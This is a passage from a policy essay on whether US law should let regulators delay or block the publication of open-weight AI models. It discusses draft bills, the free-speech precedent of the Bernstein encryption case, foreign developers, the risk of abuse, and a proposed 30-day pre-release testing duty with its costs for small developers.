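Senate negotiators have discussed a similar power. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that their draft would require companies to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of unsafe ones, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the Secretary of Commerce might also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted that nobody had published a text and that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests.

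It is unclear from press reports on the draft whether "release" includes publishing weights. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks were stalled in late September and that Senator Ted Cruz said a committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

On November 19 three House members released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would include "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text. Requiring immediate danger could make the authority too narrow for open weights. A model that might help someone build a weapon in two years poses no immediate danger on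 the day its developer publishes it, but no order could keep it private after that day.

### The free-speech objection

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, official orders that forbid speech before it happens. Requiring a licence to publish weights would be a prior restraint if weights count as speech, but Vagle considers it unclear whether they do.

The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s the US government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, that he needed an export licence to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a three-judge panel of a federal appeals court ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority found that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadlines and no proper review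 by a court. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the ruling, so it is not binding, though it is still influential. The government relaxed its rules before a rehearing took place.

A free-speech argument may also help publishers of weights less than it helped Bernstein. People can read source code, but nobody can read a model's billions of numbers and understand what they express. However, researchers do study weights to learn how models work, and exchange them for that purpose. A court could find that weights are partly speech and partly a working machine, and allow restrictions aimed at what the machine does.

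Whether a release stop raises a constitutional problem depends on its form. A company's voluntary threshold raises none, because the First Amendment restricts only the government. A short waiting period delays publication but gives no official the power to judge what the developer publishes. A licence with no deadline would repeat the faults that the judges found in 1999. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to act quickly, to go to court themselves if they wanted to forbid a film, and to prove their case there. The FRONTIER Act has deadlines and puts the burden of proof on the Secretary, but it leaves the developer to start the challenge, which could be a weakness if weights are speech.

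### Developers abroad

American restrictions on releasing models would not bind Moonshot or Z.ai when they publish from China, where the best open models now come from. The GPT-2 reproduction shows that even other American developers may publish an equivalent model before a delay ends. Restrictions would make the most difference when an American developer wanted to publish a model better than any already available to download. Since open models have recently trailed closed ones by several months, stopping that release might give defenders about that much extra time.

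Some Chinese developers also delay publication. Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3, and Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 for eleven days before publishing it. A common waiting period would require them to wait somewhat longer than they already do, so it may be easier to agree on internationally than a licence. MacCarthy argues that by exempting open models from its review, the United States is giving away something it could offer China in return for cooperation.

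A release abroad could also make an order already in force harder to defend in law. The FRONTIER Act counts help with weapons as a catastrophic risk only if the help "is not publicly available". If a Chinese company published an equally capable model, an American developer could argue that the order against its own model no longer had a legal basis. But the bill separately excludes information that people can find in a source "other than a foundation model", which suggests that its drafters did not want one dangerous model to excuse the next. The Secretary could use that wording to maintain the order, even though the order would no longer keep the ability from anyone. Congress should decide which result it wants, because the situation is likely to arise.

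### Favouritism and abuse

A company that sells access to a closed model gains when officials delay a free competing model. Large companies can also afford lawyers and testing staff that small ones can't. An official might use the power to object to a release to punish a company that had criticised the government. The official would not need to win in court, since a few months' delay can make a model out of date.

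Recent events partly support this objection. The June 2026 order against Anthropic had no interagency review, and companies now follow a review framework that the public cannot read. Written reasons, expiry dates and a burden of proof on the government would make abuse harder. The FRONTIER Act would also require reports to Congress and make its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would stop officials from using export controls for that purpose, though they could still cite a different reason.

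Industry can also press for fewer limits on open models. MacCarthy attributes the exemption for open models partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. In December the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). If officials had no power to stop releases, commercial interests would still be part of the decision, because the developer making it has them too.

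### What a minimal duty could contain

A law could require a pause before publication without creating a licence. Its requirements might be:

1. The developer tests the model, including versions modified as an attacker might modify them, against a danger level it wrote down beforehand.
2. A named senior person, who is not responsible for meeting the launch date, decides whether to publish and has the authority to refuse.
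3. The developer sends the results and the decision to a regulator 30 days before publishing the weights. It may host the model in the meantime.
4. The named person gives written reasons for the decision, and the developer publishes a summary.
5. Until publication, the developer keeps the weights encrypted on machines it controls, and limits and records access to them. Outside testers work on those machines and do not receive copies.

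The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to describe how they test models, how they decide whether to deploy them, and how they protect unpublished weights. But the bill does not require a named person with the power to refuse a release, and it lets a developer publish its risk report on the same day as the weights. An outside expert who found a serious mistake in the report would then be too late to stop the release. Requiring the report 30 days before the weights would fix that, and would match the longest period of early access in the June executive order.

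Such a duty might have prevented the WizardLM-2 mistake. Microsoft's researchers forgot to run a required test before publishing the model, and realized this within hours. Someone who had to sign off on the test results would probably have noticed that they were missing. Secure storage matters because a leak during the 30 days would be as permanent as a release.

If the developer changed the model during the 30-day wait, it would have to repeat the tests that the change might affect. Tse and colleagues recommend this retesting after any material change. The law could restart the 30 days only if the new results were worse, since a developer might otherwise leave a fault unfixed to avoid delaying the launch.

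A reckless company could still appoint someone who always said yes. The duty would leave a written record, which could help a court decide whether the company had been careless, but it would not stop the release. To stop a release, the regulator would also need a narrow power to object during the 30 days. It would have to give its own written reasons, and the objection would have an expiry date and be open to appeal. If the regulator did nothing, the company could publish on day 31.

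### What the duty would cost a small developer

Testing takes a larger share of the budget for small models than for large ones. OpenAI told NTIA in 2024 that assessing catastrophic risks takes at most a small fraction of the development cost of models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but could take a substantial part of the budget for small training runs. It gave no figures, but if a thorough set of tests cost $1 million, about the least that OpenAI assumed an attacker on gpt-oss could spend on computing, that would be 0.7% of the cost of a $150 million model and half the cost of a $2 million one.

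The other burdens are smaller or harder to measure. Renting a server with eight chips for 30 days, at $4 per chip-hour, costs about $23,000, and a developer that can't afford it could wait without hosting the model. The delay may hurt more, because if a model stays competitive for six months, a 30-day wait uses up a sixth of that time. In a company of five people, the named person would probably be a founder eager to launch, so an outside reviewer might have to take that role.

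The simplest solution is to exempt most small developers. Tse and colleagues recommend only light checks for models much less capable than the best closed ones, and OpenAI thought that cheaper models should not need tests for catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It requires a safety framework and a yearly audit only from developers that, over the previous three years, spent at least $1 billion on AI and had more than $50 million in revenue.

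The bill might still cover some start-ups by accident, because it adds the computing used for a model's original training to the computing used for later fine-tuning. A start-up that spent only a few thousand dollars lightly tuning a very large open model might therefore count as the developer of a frontier model and have to publish a risk report. Counting only the start-up's own computing would avoid this, but a cheap modification can also make a model dangerous.

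The government could do the testing for a small developer whose model is among the most capable. Senator Maria Cantwell wants scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making biological or nuclear weapons. If taxpayers paid for those tests, the developer would mainly have to wait and store the model securely.
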